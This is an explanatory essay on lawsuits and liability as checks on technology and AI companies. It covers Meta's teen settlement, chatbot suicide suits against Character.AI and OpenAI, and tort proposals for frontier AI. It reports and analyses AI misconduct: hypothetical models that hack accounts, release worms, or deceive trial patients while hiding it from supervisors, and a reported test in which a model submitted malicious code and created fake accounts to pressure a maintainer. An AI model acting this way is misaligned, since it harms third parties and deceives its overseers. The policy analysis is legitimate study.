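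Meta must pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years, and another $5 billion only if its rivals accept similar terms, according to the District of Columbia attorney general's release, which Prince Of Petworth (2026) reprinted in *In Largest Big Tech Settlement Ever*.

| Subject | What Meta must do for users under 18 |
|---|---|
| Daily time | Limit them to two hours a day on Instagram and Facebook combined, for five years |
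| Long sessions | Force a pause after 15 minutes of continuous use, and again at 60 and 90 minutes |
| Night | Block their feeds from midnight to 6 a.m. |
| School | Send no push notifications from 8 a.m. to 3 p.m. on weekdays in the school year |
| Appearance | Hide "like" counts and turn off filters that mimic cosmetic surgery |
| Feed | Let them switch to one that isn't personalized |
| Age | Learn to tell under-13s, teenagers and adults apart within a year, to a set accuracy |

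The states got the daily limit and the night blocks by agreement. A court might well have refused to order them, because Gonzalez Rogers had ruled in 2023 that Section 230 barred design claims over their absence. Colorado's attorney general called the terms "well beyond what any court has ordered or is likely to order" in *Attorney General Weiser announces historic settlement with Meta Platforms* (2026). Some critics think the agreement is a way around the First Amendment. Teenagers lose access to lawful speech, and Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jackson that it isn't clear whether users can challenge it.

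The settlement is weaker on the feed itself, which was at the center of K.G.M.'s case. According to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026), the settlement doesn't address infinite scroll, though the forced pauses should interrupt it. The personalized feed also stays on unless a teenager turns it off, and few people change their default settings.

The limits in the table depend on the age checks, so none of them apply to a 15-year-old whom Meta classifies as an adult. Better checks require collecting more data about everyone, including adults, which is Ruane's other objection.

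### Who checks Meta's work

An independent auditor, whom Meta and the states must both approve, will evaluate the changes for five years. The auditor will have access to Meta's raw data, internal documents and staff, far more than Guidehouse had when it checked the housing ads. If the auditor finds a material weakness, Meta has to write a plan to correct it, but the auditor's other recommendations don't bind the company. The states apparently have to keep the reports confidential, so parents are unlikely to see their figures.

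Earlier experience suggests that someone needs to check whether companies' safety changes work. Meta introduced special accounts for teenagers on Instagram in September 2024, while the suits were pending. A year later Arturo Béjar, a former Meta safety leader, worked with academics and advocacy groups to check 47 of Instagram's safety tools using test accounts. They judged that only 8 worked as described and that 30 were ineffective or no longer available. Meta disputed the findings. Béjar isn't neutral, since he has campaigned against the company and later testified for the states, but anyone with a few test accounts can repeat tests like these.

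Unusually, some of the deal's terms also depend on whether other companies follow. If TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat agree to equivalent obligations and comparable payments, Meta's time limit drops to an hour a day on each platform and lasts ten years, and Meta pays the extra $5 billion. This gives the states another reason to pursue the other three companies. It also suits Meta in one respect, because teenagers who reach its limit today can switch to TikTok.

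### How far the private suits contributed

The Meta settlement was public enforcement. Attorneys general negotiated it, the money goes to governments, and the claims of individuals and school districts continue. The states' joint investigation began in 2021, before most of the private suits, so the families' suits did not prompt it.

Private lawsuits probably helped bring about Meta's settlement. K.G.M.'s verdict came five months earlier and showed that a jury would blame the apps' design even after a judge had told it to ignore the posts. Her lawyers had also called Mark Zuckerberg to testify. Holly Grosshans of Common Sense Media, an advocacy group, told Jackson that Meta settled to keep more damaging evidence from becoming public and to avoid Zuckerberg's testimony in Oakland.

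Private suits may not fully explain Meta's $12 billion deal. In the same week as K.G.M.'s verdict, a New Mexico jury found against Meta in a suit brought by the state, and the judge later ordered some design changes. That case was a closer model for the other states than one woman's claim for damages. Common Sense Media's founder also pointed to legislation pending in California. And if Meta feared the private suits most, it would be odd to spend $12 billion on a deal that leaves them all in place. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, said, however, that Meta was trying to limit the damage from those suits and that it wouldn't work.

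The private suits seem to have made the states' threat more believable and so raised the price of settling. On their own, though, they would probably have led to individual settlements like the one the second Los Angeles plaintiff reached on the eve of trial. Individual plaintiffs can seldom ask for a rule that covers every teenager in the country. The fair-housing groups that sued Facebook over its ads could seek broader changes because their suit aimed to change the ad tools themselves.

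### Two suits over chatbots

Section 230 matters less for chatbots because it protects a company from liability for other people's words, and a chatbot's replies come from the company's own model. Families suing chatbot companies also start with better evidence than most plaintiffs in earlier cases, because the conversations are often still on the child's phone, but they lack the company's internal record of what it knew.

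Character.AI, made by Character Technologies, lets people talk to invented characters. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with one of them. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and its founders that October. She also sued Google, which had hired the founders and licensed the technology. The defendants argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway said she wasn't prepared at that stage to hold that the output was speech, and let most of the claims go ahead, including the product-defect claims. In January 2026 Garcia and several other families agreed to settle with Character.AI and Google on undisclosed terms.

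Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI on August 26, alleging that ChatGPT had discussed methods with him and discouraged him from telling his family. OpenAI denies responsibility, saying that he broke its terms of use and that ChatGPT told him more than 100 times to seek help.

The two suits look similar, but the companies responded at different speeds:

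| Date | Private suits | What the companies did | What governments did |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues | Character.AI announces crisis-line pop-ups and reminders after an hour of use | |
| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue Character.AI | Character.AI announces a separate model for teenagers | Texas opens an investigation |
| March 2025 | | Character.AI starts sending parents activity summaries | |
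| May 2025 | Conway lets *Garcia* proceed | | |
| August 2025 | The Raines sue OpenAI (26th) | OpenAI says parental controls are coming (26th) | 44 attorneys general write to AI companies about children (25th) |
| September 2025 | Three more families sue Character.AI | OpenAI launches parental controls (29th) | FTC opens an inquiry (11th); Senate hearing (16th) |
| October 2025 | | Character.AI announces an end to open-ended chat for under-18s (29th) | California enacts a chatbot law (13th); senators propose a ban for minors (28th) |
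| January 2026 | *Garcia* settles | OpenAI begins to estimate users' ages | California's law takes effect; Kentucky sues Character.AI |

### Did the suits cause the changes?

The timing of OpenAI's parental controls is some evidence that the Raines' lawsuit influenced their release. The company promised the controls on the day the Raines sued, before the FTC's inquiry and the Senate hearing, and released them 34 days later. That is quick enough to suggest that some of the work already existed, and the attorneys general had written to the industry the day before the suit. The suit may still have sped up the launch. Internal emails could later show whether it did, if they emerge in court and are not sealed.

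The effect of lawsuits on Character.AI is harder to determine. Its first changes, in October and December 2024, also coincided with lawsuits, but they were modest. The larger change, ending open-ended chat for anyone under 18, came a year after Garcia sued and after several weeks of simultaneous pressure from the FTC, the Senate and California. The company attributed the decision to news reports and questions from regulators, not to the lawsuits. As a defendant in several wrongful-death suits, it had an obvious reason to say that, so its explanation is weaker evidence than the timing.

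No law required the ban. California's statute makes companies that offer companion chatbots disclose that the user is talking to software, keep a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and remind minors to take a break every three hours. The day Governor Gavin Newsom signed it, he vetoed a stricter bill that could have kept most such chatbots away from children. Two weeks later, Character.AI did roughly what the vetoed bill would have required. Fear of future laws, fear of juries and bad publicity could each explain that decision, and the public record isn't enough to separate their effects.

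The lawsuits also influenced governments. Garcia and Adam Raine's father testified at the Senate hearing. The hearing would probably have happened anyway after the summer's news about chatbots and children, but it would have had weaker witnesses. Garcia also campaigned for the California law, which lets injured people sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. So the suits helped create a fixed-damages claim like the one in Illinois.

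Some companies that these families hadn't sued also made changes. In January 2026 Meta paused teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built a new version with parental controls. Meta had received the FTC's questions and was about to go on trial in New Mexico, so it was more likely responding to governments than to *Garcia* or *Raine*.

### Do the safeguards work?

Outside tests have found large gaps, although most of them measured earlier versions.

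In September 2025 two advocacy groups, ParentsTogether Action and the Heat Initiative, published a test of Character.AI. Adults posing as children talked to its characters for 50 hours and logged 669 harmful exchanges, or about one every five minutes. The test came almost a year after Garcia sued and months after the company introduced its model for teenagers and its summaries for parents. The testers were looking for harmful exchanges and decided what counted as one, so an ordinary child would presumably see fewer. But the rate was high enough to conclude that the first round of changes hadn't fixed the problem.

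The ban on open-ended chat is easier to judge in principle, because a teenager either can or can't hold a conversation with the chatbot. Its success depends on whether the company correctly identifies teenagers, since a user who gave a false birth date at sign-up gets the adult product unless the age check catches it.

OpenAI's parental controls have the same weakness. They work only when a parent and a teenager link their accounts, and the teenager can unlink them, though the parent then gets a notice. In October 2025 a Washington Post columnist got around the controls in about five minutes by logging out and opening a new account. OpenAI's age estimates, introduced three months later, are meant to apply teenage settings even to unlinked accounts.

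A more useful test would measure what a teenager sees. In August 2025, before ChatGPT had parental controls, the Center for Countering Digital Hate posed as 13-year-olds and judged that 53% of 1,200 ChatGPT responses to risky prompts were harmful. Someone could send the same prompts from a teenager's account linked to a parent's, an unlinked teenager's account that OpenAI's software has to classify by itself, and an adult's account. The gap between the first two would show how much the protection depends on parental involvement.

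The suits against OpenAI have multiplied since the controls arrived. Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents families, announced three more in October, including one over the death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib. His father, who lives in Lebanon, said in KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* that ChatGPT had persuaded his son that someone of his character was bound to suffer. The California courts are now handling 33 such cases together, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). None appears to have reached a verdict.

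States have begun to follow the families in suing OpenAI, as they followed private plaintiffs over doctors' fees and rents. Eight attorneys general sued the company separately on October 14, 2026. Their complaints share long identical passages and repeat many of the claims against Meta (Bernard and Hendrix 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). If the Meta case is a guide, the states' suits are more likely than the families' to produce binding limits on what ChatGPT can do with minors.

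### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026, nine months after agreeing to settle with Garcia. It had more than $50 million in debt and blamed high development costs, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. The lawsuits probably added to its financial problems, but the company didn't name them as the cause.

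Character.ai has since auctioned its assets. The company's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), says that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the app, the brand and the AI models with a bid of over $32 million in cash and other consideration. Disney won a license to some of the technology, along with certain legal claims held by Character.ai, for $20 million. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash part of the Smirks and Pangs bid at $24.7 million.

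That makes about $45 million in cash, against more than $50 million in debt. A bankruptcy filing pauses most suits against the company, and people with injury claims are usually paid after secured lenders and the lawyers running the case. Families who haven't settled may therefore recover little from Character.AI itself, as Clearview's class members might have if their case had gone to trial. Insurance could cover part of their claims. So could Google, which is a defendant in some of the suits and can easily pay. Families who settled in January are safer if they received the money before October, but outsiders can't tell whether they did because the terms are secret.

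The promised changes are also uncertain. As far as the public record shows, Character.AI adopted its ban on open-ended chat for minors without a court order. The company says that the buyer is committed to its safety standards and that no under-18 accounts will transfer. But a buyer in a bankruptcy sale usually takes the assets free of the old company's obligations, and a new owner that needs revenue from 21 million accounts could let teenagers back in. It would then have to comply with laws like California's, which regulate chats with minors without banning them.

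The states are again the ones asking for binding terms. A coalition of 39 states and the District of Columbia told the bankruptcy judge that he should address privacy and the protection of minors before any sale of the data, according to Law360's *AGs Say Character.AI Chats Must Be Protected In Ch. 11 Sale*. The draft sale contract included none of their nine conditions, although the judge could still add them to the order approving the sale (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*).

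Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, argues that the court should pause the sale until it knows whether the company built its models on data it had no right to collect. The privacy case for waiting is strong because a child's conversations are hard to remove from a trained model. But the app loses value as users leave, and a lower sale price means less money for creditors, including the families. The judge is due to hear the arguments on December 7 and 8, and the company expects to close the sale at the end of the month.

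## Tort and class actions as a way to govern advanced AI

Character.AI's bankruptcy limits what the families suing it can collect from the company, whatever damages a jury awards. The same limit would matter far more if a frontier developer, a company that builds the most capable general-purpose models, caused a disaster. Some legal scholars still want liability to be the main check on these companies. Nobody has yet brought the kind of suit they have in mind, so their argument relies mostly on economic theory. Existing suits over scoring systems, feeds and chatbots can test only parts of it.

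### The argument for relying on liability

Tort law already covers AI developers. The Hyperdimensional newsletter essay *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* describes tort liability as "ambient", meaning it applies unless a law explicitly removes it, and no US law does so for software as a whole. RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (2024), by Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey, explains what this could mean for developers whose models cause large-scale harm or help someone else cause it.

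*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives three examples of harm for which an AI developer might already have to pay damages under tort law. In the first, a model under test writes a computer worm that escapes and damages millions of machines. In the second, a user asks a model to make money, and it hacks into bank accounts. In the third, a criminal builds a worm with a model that the developer released without reasonable safeguards.

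A careful developer whose system caused harm would owe nothing under negligence, the usual standard, but would have to pay under strict liability. Courts apply strict liability to a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as keeping wild animals or storing explosives in a populated area, and rarely add to the list.

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, starts from the fact that frontier AI developers collect the profits from a risky model while other people bear much of the risk. For climate change, economists usually recommend a tax, because a ton of carbon dioxide does roughly the same damage wherever it comes from. Nobody can work out a similar tax for training a model. But if a model hurts someone, a court can often trace the harm to it and make the developer pay.

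The argument also depends on who knows most about the risks. A regulator has to decide in advance which precautions work, but the people who understand a new model best usually work for its developer. Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the developer. Strict liability also gives developers a reason to invent precautions that nobody else uses yet. Suppose a developer could spend $30 million to invent a monitoring method that would prevent $100 million of expected harm. A jury deciding a negligence case might not blame the company for failing to invent it, but a company that had to pay for all the harm would expect to save money by inventing it.

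A developer might also misjudge the risks of its own model. Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that the companies most eager to release models will be those that most underestimate the danger. To address this, Weil would require developers to buy liability insurance, with more coverage for more dangerous models. An insurer would have to price the risk before release, and a developer that couldn't persuade an insurer or its own investors to cover the risk couldn't release the model.

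### Delay, cause and unwelcome evidence

Lawsuits come after the harm, which is an obvious objection to relying on them. Weil replies that the expected damages, rather than the award itself, change a company's behavior, and that a legislature could set the liability rules before anyone is hurt. Earlier cases give some reason to doubt the deterrent effect, since TransUnion lost one suit over its terrorist alerts and still didn't fully fix them. Courts are also slow to produce rules that developers could use to predict their liability, because most cases settle.

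It can also be hard to prove what caused the harm. If a thief uses a model to steal someone's bank password, the victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which model. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), points out that this could push a developer that cares only about its legal exposure toward the riskier choice of publishing a dangerous model's weights, the numbers that make it work. A company that runs a model on its own computers can keep logs, which might later prove that a hacker used it. If the company publishes the weights, anyone can run a copy, and the company has no logs of what they do. Under negligence, a jury could at least blame the developer for deciding to publish.

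Ramakrishnan's most serious worry is that liability discourages companies from finding out what their models can do. If a test reveals a danger, a plaintiff can use the results to prove that the company knew about it, which can lead to punitive damages. Makers of toxic chemicals have faced the same incentive to avoid testing. But testing can also help a defendant, and OpenAI relies on its pre-release tests in its answer to the Raine family's suit. It is hard to say which effect is stronger. Even a small loss of information would be harmful, though, because the public depends heavily on developers to discover the risks.

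Ramakrishnan would let a case go to a jury without further proof of carelessness when a model did something that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it, such as theft or urging someone to commit suicide. This would help plaintiffs who can't find an expert witness. Many independent experts used to work for the large developers, may still own shares in them, and rely on them for access to models.

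Ramakrishnan has become less confident in tort law. A 2024 Wall Street Journal article was headlined "Tort Law Is the Best Way to Regulate AI". Two years later, as dangerous capabilities emerged, Ramakrishnan concluded that regulation before release is urgent and that liability alone could make some problems worse.

### A company can lose only what it owns

Suppose a developer's model has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $500 billion in harm. The expected harm is $500 million a year. If the developer is worth $20 billion, it can lose at most that much, so its expected loss is $20 million a year, or 4% of the expected harm.

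A precaution that halved the chance of harm would be worth $250 million a year to the public and $10 million to the company. Cutting the damage from $500 billion to $100 billion, without changing the odds, would be worth $400 million a year to the public but nothing to the company, which would go bankrupt either way.

Weil accepts this point. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which set out the original proposal, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters too large for anyone to compensate.

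Ramakrishnan thinks negligence handles this problem better than strict liability, because a careful company may not have to pay at all. In the example, if the second precaution gave the company an even chance of persuading a jury that it had been careful, the precaution would be worth $10 million a year to the company. That is better than nothing, but only one-fortieth of its value to the public.

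A first disaster could also make a second more likely. A company that expected the first lawsuit to bankrupt it would have little more to lose, so it might gamble on a risky new model while the case was in court, hoping to earn enough to survive.

The $20 billion figure is invented. Google's parent company is worth trillions of dollars and could in principle pay for a $500 billion disaster. The gap between the harm and what the developer can pay is therefore widest for smaller developers, and for disasters so large that no company could pay.

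### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil proposes charging developers for the risk of a catastrophe when something smaller goes wrong. In one example, a company uses an AI system to run a clinical trial. The system has trouble recruiting patients, so it deceives and pressures people into joining and hides this from its supervisors. The drug injures 100 of them, causing each $100,000 in harm. A jury decides that releasing the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected harm of $2 billion. The jury divides that amount among the 100 patients, adding $20 million in punitive damages for each.

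The punitive award is 200 times the compensation. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards much above nine times the compensation would be constitutional. Courts also normally require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages. A legislature could drop that requirement, but a statute might not be able to remove the limit on the ratio, because it comes from the Constitution.

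Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a general formula for one plaintiff's punitive damages:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the expected harm from disasters too large to compensate. CP is the plaintiff's loss, and CT is all compensable harm that the developer could expect to cause. EP measures how much precautions against the plaintiff's kind of injury would also reduce the risk of catastrophe, and EA is the average of that measure across all compensable injuries. The award is therefore smaller when the injury has little to do with the catastrophic risk.

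The size of CT matters a great deal. Weil suggests that a court could estimate it from the harm the system has actually done. That is simpler, but it makes the award too small if the accident was unlikely. In the clinical-trial example, the developer faces the full $2 billion in advance only if the smaller accident was certain to happen. If it had a 10% chance, the developer's expected bill was $200 million. Dividing by the expected harm corrects this, but it can produce awards that the company can't pay. The table returns to the $20 billion developer, which should face $500 million a year, and leaves out compensation and insurance:

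| Chance of the smaller accident each year | Punitive damages needed if it happens | What the company can pay | Company's expected cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $1 billion | $1 billion | $500 million |
| 10% | $5 billion | $5 billion | $500 million |
| 2.5% | $20 billion | $20 billion | $500 million |
| 1% | $50 billion | $20 billion | $200 million |
| 0.1% | $500 billion | $20 billion | $20 million |

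The remedy works in this example only if a related smaller accident has at least a 2.5% chance of happening each year. If such accidents are as rare as the catastrophe, the company is in the same position as it would be without the remedy. Weil concedes that the approach fails when smaller accidents are unlikely, but sees no strong reason to expect them to be.

Developers might also learn to prevent the warning shots without preventing the catastrophe. The discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* acknowledges this danger and suggests weighting the formula's EP term heavily. A court would then need a good estimate of how the two risks move together, which may be the hardest number in the formula to find.

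A jury would also have to estimate the chance of something that didn't happen. Weil suggests testing whether the model could cause a particular kind of catastrophe and, separately, how likely it would be to try. Two honest experts could easily disagree by a factor of ten, and the award would change by the same factor. Weil replies that regulators have to make the same guess earlier, before a system has failed in a revealing way. That is fair, but a regulator can respond to its guess by ordering a delay or another test, while a jury can only award damages.

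An economic model by Chen et al. supports part of Weil's idea. In the model, making companies pay more than the actual harm for ordinary accidents can reduce excessive autonomy in AI products and leave society better off. But when companies can do research aimed specifically at extreme risks, liability can't produce the best outcome, and regulation that limits those risks can do better.

### What three surveys of past cases measured

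Stewart's survey covers 168 cases over automated decisions, from 19 countries. Claimants succeeded in most of the 120 cases that had ended, but success was closely tied to access to evidence about the system. Those with access succeeded in 101 of 109 cases, and those without it succeeded in 1 of 11. In that one case, California reversed mass lockouts from unemployment benefits after a public outcry.

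The difference probably has several causes besides lawyers' reluctance to take cases they can't prove. Claimants who get the evidence and find nothing wrong may drop the case, which would leave mostly strong cases among those with access. Judges may also be more willing to order disclosure when a claim already looks strong. Stewart acknowledges all of this and doesn't argue that access caused the wins.

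The coding makes the pattern harder to interpret. Claimants counted as having partial access if they could make a specific, testable claim about the system, so a strong claim could itself count as access. Stewart coded every case alone, then recoded 50 of them two weeks later and reached the same result on the outcome in 48. This shows that the coding was consistent, but not that someone else would agree with it. There were also 48 cases that hadn't ended. If every unfinished case with access failed and every one without it succeeded, the success rates would be 72% and 64%, respectively. That won't happen, but it shows how much the comparison could still change.

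The biggest problem with using these results to judge whether companies changed is the definition of success. It included any settlement of $50,000 or more, as well as judgments, court orders and formal findings by regulators, so a company that paid $50,000 and kept its system counted the same as one that withdrew it. Government agencies and well-funded public interest groups also brought 85 of the resolved cases, and they had access to evidence in all of them. In cases with private lawyers, excluding suits against online platforms, claimants won 17 of 17 with access to evidence and 1 of 8 without it.

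Chien and colleagues searched for US legal actions over algorithmic discrimination and selected 15, including complaints to regulators. Their main table lists 13, of which six had settled by May 2025. Federal agencies brought three of those six, and prisoners brought one against New York's parole board. The other two were private suits against companies, the Allstate and SafeRent cases. None of the 13 concerns a general-purpose model, and the survey doesn't cover what companies did after settling.

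The Knight-Georgetown Institute and its partners reviewed nearly 100 remedies and settlements from technology, tobacco, opioid and gambling cases. They sorted the terms by type, such as outside monitors, audits, design changes and public archives of company documents. A few came from private suits. For example, a class settlement over CLEAR, a Thomson Reuters tool for looking people up, required new privacy defaults, audits of how customers use the product, and a lower default limit on search results. Many of the strongest terms came from attorneys general or the FTC. The tobacco settlement, for instance, set aside $52 million for oversight. The review doesn't measure whether the terms worked.

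### Do the conditions for change hold for advanced AI?

The private suits that changed algorithmic systems usually had plaintiffs who could show that a system had harmed them, evidence of how it worked, and a defendant able to pay. The changes were also easier to trust when outsiders could check them. Few of these conditions hold for the risks that most worry Weil and Ramakrishnan.

| | Identifiable victims | Evidence | Solvent defendant | Remedy that someone can check |
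|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pirated books | Yes, from a list of titles | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| AI agents acting improperly in 2026 | Few with any real loss | Mostly from the developer's own reports | Yes | Partly |
| A disaster larger than the company | Yes, perhaps millions | Only if records survive | No | Too late for the victims |

The agent incidents are the closest so far to Weil's warning shots. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported that no harm resulted. In October, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. One model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about unsolved murders, which the police system marked as spam.

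A maintainer who lost an afternoon, or an officer who spent a minute on a false tip, could claim almost nothing. Negligence law mainly covers physical injury and property damage, though Ramakrishnan would extend it to some financial and emotional harm when a model behaves like a human wrongdoer. Deciding whom to sue over the British test would also be hard, because a government institute ran it with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off.

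Weil's formula could in theory produce a large award even here, because it depends on the plaintiff's share of the compensable harm, not its size. If one person suffered the only loss, worth $500, that person could receive the whole punitive sum. But if that sum were $500 million, it would be a million times the compensation, so the constitutional limit would be hardest to meet in the cases Weil most wants to use.

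The clearest change after these incidents came without a lawsuit, when Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Anyone checking this would have to rely on the company's own reports. The Philadelphia police complained that Anthropic had taken two months to detect and report the false tip. A developer that expected to be sued over each such report might take longer to make one or disclose less.

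### What the Anthropic book settlement changed

A copyright class action against Anthropic met the conditions much better. Authors sued in August 2024 because the company had downloaded millions of books from pirate sites. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training a model on books was fair use, but that building a library from pirated copies wasn't. He certified a class the next month, and within weeks the parties agreed to settle.

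The potential damages explain why Anthropic settled quickly. Copyright law allows statutory damages of up to $150,000 for each work that a company willfully copies, so a class covering about 480,000 titles could in theory have won about $72 billion. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,100 a title before legal fees. The settlement received final approval in July 2026, according to The Rio Times.

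Anthropic also had to destroy the pirated copies, but it didn't have to retrain its models or stop training on books it buys. The authors gave up only claims over past conduct and kept any claims over the models' output. Anthropic had started buying and scanning printed books before the authors sued, so the suit probably didn't cause that change. HireVue had similarly begun to drop facial analysis before applicants sued it.

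The settlement probably affects other developers mainly by putting a price on piracy. A company that can buy a used book for a few dollars has little reason to risk paying thousands of dollars for a pirated copy. But the settlement didn't set a legal precedent. Companies also rarely disclose where their training data came from, so outsiders can't tell how many have stopped using pirated books.

Lawsuits over AI safety can't be expected to produce the same result, because nobody can list the people a model might have harmed if it had been slightly more capable. In the copyright case against Anthropic, each author could identify a particular book, the law set damages for copying it, and the company could afford to pay them.

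### Will insurers price the risk?

Liability is supposed to make insurers judge how dangerous a model is, but some would rather not cover AI at all. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large insurers, including W. R. Berkley, had asked US regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from business policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for the industry, published optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could use from January 2026.

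These exclusions mostly affect businesses that use AI, and specialist insurers sell some separate cover. The exclusions still weaken the argument for liability, because an insurer that excludes a risk doesn't inspect it or reward a company for reducing it. A company that has to bear the loss itself may become more careful, but only for losses up to the value of its assets.

If the law required insurance, as Weil proposes, an insurer could keep a model off the market by refusing to cover it. Insurers would then act somewhat like a licensing agency, but they would be protecting their own money and wouldn't have to explain their decisions to the public. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that insurers usually cap what they will pay and may be unable to insure catastrophic AI risk. Researchers also disagree about how closely insurers supervise their customers.

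As a compromise, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires US nuclear reactor operators to buy insurance but limits their liability, so the public bears part of the risk of the worst accidents. Weil opposes copying it for AI. Engineers know how to run a reactor safely, but nobody yet knows how to guarantee the safety of a highly capable model, so Weil wants developers to bear the whole risk.

### New liability rules in Europe and the United States

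The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on the market from December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must therefore prove that the software was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. Companies can also be liable for defects that arise later, through updates or continued learning, while the product is still under their control.

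The directive addresses the evidence problem that Stewart's survey describes. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link that is likely but excessively difficult to prove because of technical complexity.

The directive covers only death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, property damage, and the loss of personal data files. It doesn't cover discrimination or purely financial loss, so it wouldn't help someone like Mary Louis or Derek Mobley. It provides compensation but no punitive damages, so it can't implement Weil's remedy. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

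The most direct proposal in the US Congress is the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to the news site Transformer. That description fits the 2026 agent incidents, although people who lost almost nothing would still have little reason to sue. The draft would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, who could provide evidence before any suit. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

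The Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns on AI risk, published a model bill for states in July. It would impose strict liability on frontier developers and let people sue individually or as a class, up to six years after discovering an injury. Developers couldn't use arbitration clauses to keep cases out of court or use contracts to pass the cost to their customers. These terms would remove obstacles to suing, but they wouldn't increase what a bankrupt company can pay.

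Judges may also change the law themselves. Courts often follow the American Law Institute's summaries of tort law, and in October 2024 the institute approved a project on civil liability for AI. State legislatures are moving faster. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, on subjects from deepfakes to rogue systems. In 2025 the legal scholar Kevin Frazier defended a proposed federal moratorium on state AI rules, arguing that differing state liability rules would slow innovation and hurt small developers. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) objected that the moratorium would remove emerging accountability without replacing it.

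### Licensing and mandatory testing

A licensing system would stop a company from releasing a dangerous model until a regulator approved it, and mandatory testing would make the company look for dangers even if it would rather not know about them. Both act before harm occurs, and neither depends on the company's wealth. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, another bill before Congress, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.

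Rules that apply before release can also address harms that tort law can't. Suppose one company publishes a model, a foreign competitor learns from it, and a third company rushes out an unsafe product to keep up. Weil accepts that no court would hold the first company liable and suggests that publishing model weights may need direct regulation. Weil also concedes that liability works poorly when companies can move abroad, when governments take over AI projects, or when the harm is election interference rather than injury to a particular person.

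Weil objects to relying on regulators because they would have to write rules for a technology that nobody knows how to make safe, so some rules would be too strict and others would achieve nothing. New York City's audit law for hiring software supports this concern, since it sets no minimum result and few employers appear to follow it. But inspections of federal contractors in the 1970s had effects on who became a manager that lasted for decades, while individual lawsuits did much less. A license that the regulator can actually refuse is more like those inspections than like the audit law.

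Many experts have doubted that the US would adopt strict rules. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, asked 24 US specialists to rate 11 kinds of measure over three rounds. The specialists rated mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on who may develop AI as the least promising, and voluntary standards and incentives to find and disclose risks as the most promising. The ratings combined desirability and feasibility, so a low rating could reflect doubts about Congress. The specialists answered in January and February 2025, before the agent incidents and the current bills.

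For now, the US relies heavily on courts. *The Role Of Operational Data In Tech Platform Liability Suits* (Hinton, Javed and Sappenfield, 2026) describes litigation as a de facto substitute for regulating large technology platforms. Its authors are consultants who analyze data for such cases, so they have an interest in the trend, but their account of the work is useful. Experts use samples, system logs and old data to test whether a company's safeguards worked as the company claimed. A regulator could ask for the same analysis every year, before anyone was hurt, and compare the results across companies.

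Ramakrishnan suggests ways to use liability to encourage testing. A developer that loses a suit could owe extra damages if it hadn't hired independent experts to look for that kind of harm or had failed to disclose the harm. After a catastrophe, its directors could be personally liable for not having hired such experts. The risk of losing their own savings would give directors a strong reason to order the tests, even at a company that couldn't pay for the disaster. But directors' assets are also limited, and Ramakrishnan doubts that any version of liability would be enough without rules that apply before release.
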